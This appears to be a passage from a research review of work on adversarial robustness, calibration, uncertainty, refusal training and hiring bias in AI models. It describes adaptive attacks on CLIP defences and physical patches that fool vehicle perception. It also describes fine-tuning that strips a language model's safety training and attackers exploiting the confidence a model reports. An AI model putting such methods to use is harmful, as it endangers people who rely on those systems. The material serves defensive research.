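Self-Calibrated Consistency seems to improve robustness more than fine-tuning does, with almost no downside. But a robust accuracy figure depends on how strong the attack was.

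Testing with a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. In Dong and colleagues' tests at a perturbation budget of 3/255, the fine-tuning method PMG-FT beat TeCoA by 3.0 points under PGD but by only 0.2 points under AutoAttack. Most of its lead under PGD came from images that PGD failed to break but the stronger AutoAttack could.

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, and even a strong attack can fail if it doesn't. Against a system that repairs images, for example, the attacker would look for changes that still work after the repair. If the repair uses random noise, the changes would need to work on average over many random draws.

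Liu and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive, but they also state that the attacker has "no access to test-time operations". The attacker knows everything about plain CLIP but doesn't know the repair exists. The 51.7 per cent accuracy could therefore fall considerably under an attack adapted to the defence.

One of their results supports this concern. On PCAM, a set of tissue images with and without cancer, accuracy with the defence in place was 54.4 per cent for clean images and 70.0 per cent for attacked ones. That can't happen under a worst-case attack, because the attacker could do better by leaving the images alone. The attack probably revealed the true class of each image by pushing the image away from it. With only two classes, a repair that pushed the image back would often land on the right one.

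Another experiment fits that explanation. Liu and colleagues guided the repair with CLIP's prediction for the original, clean image, which a real system wouldn't have. This improved the average across the datasets, but on PCAM it cut accuracy under attack to 47.5 per cent. The random noise is a further reason for caution, because classifying noisy copies produced most of the method's gain over the counterattack alone, and an attacker who planned for the noise might remove much of it.

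The hierarchical method's figures are more trustworthy. Its defence is in the weights, so an attacker who has the weights can attack it directly. Dong and colleagues state that all their evaluations were adaptive, and at 1/255 the method scored 44.3 per cent under PGD, 43.6 under CW and 42.7 under AutoAttack. These scores are close, which suggests that PGD missed little. The abstracts of the path-simplex paper and *Robust SuperAlignment* don't mention adaptive attacks, but both methods also put their defence in the weights, where a standard white-box attack would reach it.

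The 51.7 and 44.3 per cent are therefore not comparable. The fine-tuned models in Liu and colleagues' comparison were also weaker than they could have been. On the 15 datasets shared by the two studies, TeCoA averaged about 28 per cent under attack in Liu and colleagues' tests and 39 per cent in Dong and colleagues', even though Dong and colleagues' attack took twice as many steps. Liu and colleagues had trained TeCoA on TinyImageNet, a much smaller collection than ImageNet, which probably explains much of the gap.

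*Test-Time Defense towards Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of CLIP* (2026), by other researchers, says that developing an effective, efficient and universal defence of this type is still a critical challenge, partly because CLIP also supports tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them.

### Attacks in the physical world

In all these tests, the attacker controls the exact pixel values that reach the model. An attacker on a street has to print a pattern or build an object, which a camera then captures in changing light and at different distances and angles. Physical tests show which attacks still work under these conditions.

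AngleRoCL, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Wenjun Ji, Tsang, Guo and others, examines how viewing angle affects adversarial patches made with text-to-image generators. These patches are patterns that mislead a vision model when they appear in a scene. A*STAR CFAR reports that the paper's method produces patches that are substantially better at staying effective across viewpoints. This matters for testing because the viewing angle changes constantly as a car approaches a roadside patch, so a detector that passes a test against an ordinary patch might still fail against one designed for many angles.

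Related work at the centre gives further reasons to test in the physical world. DepthVanish, another NeurIPS 2025 paper, covers attacks on stereo depth systems, which use two cameras to judge distance. Simple repeated textures failed to mislead these systems in physical tests, but patterns the researchers optimised for the purpose misled leading ones. OBJVanish, an ICML 2026 paper, shows how to design objects that lidar-based detectors miss. Lidar measures distance with laser light, and adding it to a car's cameras may not be enough to protect the car from such attacks.

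The defence ministry's test platform for self-driving vehicles also includes physical attacks. In the centre's own account, Zhang calls it the country's largest and says it covers at least 14 models and six datasets. One of his examples is a patch that distorts a car's depth estimates when someone carries it across a pedestrian crossing. The slides give no success rates for the attacks or the defences.

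### Keeping a language model's safety training

Language models can lose their protection without anyone attacking their inputs. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A company may then fine-tune a model on its own documents for a task such as summarising insurance claims. This can weaken the safety training even if the documents are harmless, and someone with bad intentions can weaken it on purpose.

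Safe Delta, an ICML 2025 paper by Ning Lu, Ong and others, aims to prevent this. A*STAR describes it as a framework that consistently preserves a model's safety during fine-tuning on diverse datasets. This diversity matters because a firm that offers fine-tuning as a service can't know what its customers will upload. A defence tuned to one kind of data might fail on another, or protect the model so heavily that it learns nothing new. Evaluating any such method therefore requires measuring both how often the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests and how well it does the customer's task, similar to measuring robust and clean accuracy.

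Safe Delta can help only if whoever controls the fine-tuning chooses to use it. That is realistic for a firm that runs a fine-tuning service or a company adapting a model in good faith, but someone who downloads an open model to remove its safeguards would leave Safe Delta out. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open models are only three to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, and they describe the safeguards on open models as relatively easy to remove. They want research on protections that survive later fine-tuning. For now, they consider careful filtering of the original training data the hardest safeguard to remove, because it keeps the model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

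## Checking confidence, explanations and fairness

Robust accuracy is an average over many inputs. A doctor who gets a single answer from a model needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, and perhaps why the model gave it. An employer who screens thousands of job applications with a model also needs to know whether it treats applicants equally. CFAR's researchers have written several papers on confidence, a few on fairness and almost nothing on explanation.

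### Measuring calibration

The usual measure, expected calibration error, compares each level of stated confidence with how often the model is right at that level, then averages the gaps. A tiny change in the model's predictions can change this error sharply. Suppose half the scans in a set show cancer, and a model gives every scan a 50 per cent chance. The model is useless but perfectly calibrated, so its error is 0. Now suppose it improves slightly, giving 51 per cent to every scan with cancer and 49 per cent to every scan without. Its error rises to 0.49, because all of the 51 per cent scans show cancer and none of the 49 per cent scans do.

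Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, work with a newer measure that avoids such jumps. It applies to yes-or-no predictions:

smCE(f) = sup over h of E[ h(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ]

Here X is an input, f(X) is the model's probability that the answer is yes, and Y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The function h gives each probability a weight between −1 and 1. It must also be 1-Lipschitz, so two probabilities 0.02 apart get weights no more than 0.02 apart. E is the average over all inputs, and sup (supremum) is the highest average that any permitted h can reach.

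If a model always reports 0.9 and is right 70 per cent of the time, the average of Y − f(X) is 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. The best h gives 0.9 a weight of −1, so the smooth calibration error is 0.2. In the cancer example, the weights for 0.49 and 0.51 can hardly differ, so the error is about 0.005 instead of 0.49.

A low error on the training data isn't enough, since the model has already seen those answers. Futami and Nitanda prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

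error on new data ≤ error on training data + a·R·(log 2n)² + b/√n + √(2 log(3/δ)/n)

The terms after the training error bound the generalisation gap. Here n is the number of training examples, a and b are fixed constants, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of the same type could fit random labels.

To keep the training error low, the researchers look at the functional gradient, which shows how each of the model's outputs should change to reduce the loss. With the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, this gradient is f(X) − Y. No weight in the definition is larger than 1, so the calibration error can't exceed the average size of these differences. Shrinking the differences on the training data, with a simple enough type of model, therefore improves both accuracy and calibration.

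Futami and Nitanda apply this to three methods. Gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, needs roughly twice as many rounds and four times as much data to halve the guaranteed error. Kernel boosting, which adds smooth functions instead of trees, needs four times as many rounds and 16 times as much data. They derive similar conditions for two-layer neural networks.

These guarantees leave out most of the models people worry about. A large network that can memorise wrong labels can also fit random ones, which makes R so large that the bound is almost uninformative. The result for trees requires them to be at least as deep as the number of input features, although shallow trees often work well in practice. With 30 features, such a tree could have about a billion end points, and the bound would be useful only with far more than a billion training examples. The other two results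 assume that a clear margin separates the classes in the training data.

The bound also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, so it may not hold under distribution shift. Because the error is an average, a model that meets the guarantee could still be overconfident about one group of patients.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A dog-breed classifier given a photo of a kitchen has to pick a breed, and it may do so with high confidence. It lacks a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A blurred photo of a dog involves aleatoric uncertainty instead, because more training data wouldn't make the photo clearer.

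A single probability can't express this ignorance. Someone might give heads a 50 per cent chance both for a coin she has never tossed and for one that came up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Bayesian methods can tell the two cases apart by averaging over many plausible versions of a model, but this takes a lot of computation for large networks.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) uses possibility theory instead. A possibility function gives every hypothesis a score between 0 and 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, but the highest must equal 1. For the untossed coin, every bias can score 1, because nothing rules any out. After 1,000 tosses, only biases near 50 per cent keep a high score.

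The method, called DAPPr, first scores every possible set of network weights by how well it fits the training data, with 1 for the best fit. It then gives each possible prediction for an image the highest score among the weights that would produce it, whereas a Bayesian method would take an average.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a large network, so DAPPr trains a network to approximate them. For each class k, the network outputs a positive number α_k, and the score of a prediction p is:

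α₀^α₀ · Π (p_k / α_k)^α_k

Here α₀ is the sum of the α values, and Π multiplies the terms for all the classes. Suppose the network outputs (8, 2) for husky and wolf. A prediction of 80 per cent husky scores 1, and an even split scores about 0.15. If the network outputs (80, 20), the best prediction is the same, but an even split scores almost zero. DAPPr measures epistemic uncertainty as the number of classes divided by α₀, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

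To derive the training loss, Ni and colleagues assume that the network is large enough to change its answer on one training example without affecting the others. The resulting loss function takes about ten lines of code and replaces the usual one. The derivation covers only the training examples, so tests are needed to show whether α₀ drops when the network is shown a kitchen.

The table shows how well each method separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The ensemble combines ten ordinary networks.

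| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Best rival single model | DAPPr | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.2 | 91.7 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.4 | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| Bird species | Textures | 67.8 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| Bird species | Scenes | 55.7 | 59.4 | 47.2 |
| Dog breeds | Scenes | 78.7 | 78.8 | 75.9 |

DAPPr usually matches or slightly beats the best rival, though its lead in accuracy is sometimes larger. On the bird species, it got 56.0 per cent right, compared with 51.8 for the next-best single model and 47.2 for ordinary training. Its uncertainty also fell steadily as Ni and colleagues added training data, as epistemic uncertainty should. The uncertainty from evidential deep learning, an older method of the same kind, sometimes rose.

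Much of the performance comes from an extra penalty on high α values for wrong classes. Without it, the average detection score for the bird classifier fell from 72.2 to 53.7. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty with a general principle of possibility theory, but it isn't part of the derivation from the weights, so the scores are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on science questions. DAPPr gave the highest accuracy and cut expected calibration error from 11.3 to 3.1 per cent, although a rival method cut it further, to 2.3 per cent.

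### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, rarely answer that they don't know. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that these models write more before wrong answers to factual questions than before right ones. In some cases a model reasons at length, reaches no conclusion and then guesses. In others it finds the right answer early but later abandons it. Most of the team is at Tsinghua University, but Ong is also an author.

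Their training method has three stages:

1. The researchers put each training question to the model many times. If any of its answers is right, the question counts as known.
2. GPT-4 writes model reasoning for both cases. For a known question, it gives the right answer with evidence, considers alternatives and confirms the answer. For an unknown one, it considers several candidates, finds none convincing and ends with "Sorry, I don't know". The model trains on these examples.
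3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model with 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

These rewards determine how cautious the model becomes. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than −0.5 whenever p is above 25 per cent. The training can therefore favour answering even when the model is probably wrong. A hospital would presumably want a higher threshold, which would require different rewards.

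Yang and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 general-knowledge and science questions. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason:

| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting it to admit ignorance | 28.1% | 2.7% | 69.1% | 30.8 |
| Training on a larger model's reasoning | 38.4% | 0.9% | 60.7% | 39.3 |
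| Reinforcement learning, no reward for declining | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% | 47.5 |
| BARREL | 40.7% | at least 29% | at most 30% | 61.5 |

The reliability score equals accuracy plus r(1 − r), where r is the share of questions the model declines. BARREL's figures for declined and wrong answers follow from this formula. Yang and colleagues emphasise the rise in reliability from 39.3 to 61.5, but ordinary reinforcement learning is a stronger comparison. BARREL's accuracy was 6.5 points lower than that method's, and its rate of wrong answers was at least 22 points lower.

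The reliability score slightly favors models that decline to answer. If the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning refused a random quarter of the questions, its score would rise from 47.5 to about 54, even though it would be no better at identifying which questions it would get wrong. BARREL scored well above 54, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have answered incorrectly.

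Better confidence estimates can also help attackers. In an ICLR 2025 paper listed by A*STAR CFAR, Brian Formento, Foo and See-Kiong Ng found that attackers can exploit the confidence a language model reports when asked.

### Explanation

CFAR's output on explanation falls well short of A*STAR's aim for ETAI, which is to show how models actually reason. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 109 papers on seven of the centre's conference lists (ICLR and ICML for 2025 and 2026, and AAAI, CVPR and EMNLP for 2026) is mainly about explaining a model's decisions. The pillar is new, so this may change.

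The closest work is a paper on answering "why" questions about videos, by Paritosh Parmar, Eric Peh and Basura Fernando, in A*STAR's *6 Papers Accepted at CVPR 2026*. One part of their system extracts a chain of causes and effects from the video, and another uses that chain to answer the question. Users can see the chain behind an answer, but not how the system arrived at that chain. A*STAR's *12 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26* includes a somewhat similar system that answers questions about step-by-step tasks by combining a language model with separate modules that learn how the steps relate.

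Other work predicts a model's errors without explaining them. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2024) presents a "mentor" network trained to predict when another network, the "mentee", will misclassify an image. Mengmi Zhang is an adjunct member of CFAR. Mentors that learned from the mentee's mistakes on slightly altered adversarial images could also predict its mistakes on ordinary images and on images unlike its training data. An improved version, SuperMentor, outperformed the basic mentors on ImageNet.

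A hospital could use such a mentor to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, but the warning wouldn't show what had gone wrong. If most errors came from one old scanner, for example, the mentor might learn to recognise that scanner's grainy images, even if the real cause was the way its operators positioned patients. Removing the grain would then not prevent the errors. The mentor can predict errors from any sign that tends to accompany them, but an explanation has to identify something that would change the mentee's answer if it were different. The mentor's warnings also need explaining, because it is a neural network too.

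### Auditing language models for hiring bias

*GenderCARE* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) dealt with gender bias in language models. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), the centre's newer hiring audit, covers both gender and ethnicity. Many employers delete names from applications before anyone screens them, so the audit tested whether the remaining details still affect a language model's choices.

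1. The researchers collected 100 Singapore job adverts in 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a neutral résumé for each job. It included minor weaknesses, so that a model's rating could go up as well as down.
3. The researchers added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, and male or female. One Chinese man's section lists Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers, while one Malay man's lists Malay, the martial art silat and helping at a mosque.
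4. Five versions for each group, plus the neutral original, made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all.
5. Eighteen language models judged them in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between an altered résumé and its neutral original, seeing each pair in both orders. For shortlisting, it scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the highest scorers for each job made the list.

Tan and colleagues asked models to guess ethnicity and gender from the added details. The models scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender, where 1 is perfect, and thirty-two Singapore professionals did about as well. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while the clues to gender were mainly activities and hobbies.

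An unbiased model would choose each group's résumés in half of the direct comparisons. These are the average rates at which the models preferred them to the neutral originals:

| Occupations | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Neutral | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

The résumés for every group beat the neutral one, probably because the extra section made the candidate look more rounded. The bias is in the differences between groups. Across the 18 models, the gap between the most and least favored of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points.

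In shortlisting, all 41 résumés for a job should have tied. Instead, the average group had a résumé among the top scorers for only about 30 per cent of jobs, and the gap between groups averaged 6.3 points. A one-point difference in score can keep someone off the list. Chinese men ranked highest overall under both methods. Indian candidates did worst in direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in shortlisting. Shortlisting favoured men in all four ethnic groups, but direct comparisons favoured women among Malay and Indian candidates.

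The average gap differed a lot between models. It was 3.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 12.0 for Gemma 3 12B, and larger models were not reliably fairer. All 18 models came out in 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

A robotics club may suggest useful skills, so Tan and colleagues repeated the direct comparisons with four models and résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version still won most often with all four. The gap ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. Hobbies therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Mandarin could be useful with customers even in jobs whose adverts don't mention it.

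When the models had to write two or three sentences giving their reasons before deciding, the average gap rose to 7.2 points under both methods. The rise may be due to chance, since about half the models became fairer and half less fair. A written reason can also justify a biased choice without revealing what caused it.

Because everything else in the résumés was identical, the experiment shows that the added sections changed the models' choices. It can't show how many real applicants lose interviews this way, because the researchers deliberately used stereotypes, an AI wrote the résumés, and no recruiter reviewed the decisions. The study also didn't compare the models with human recruiters. Although a model can infer a candidate's ethnicity, it might not use that inference to choose candidates. It might simply rate robotics above silat, which would still disadvantage Malay applicants.

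Tan and colleagues point out that if an employer deleted languages and hobbies as well as names, this would also remove information that recruiters may legitimately want, such as whether a nurse can speak to patients in Malay.
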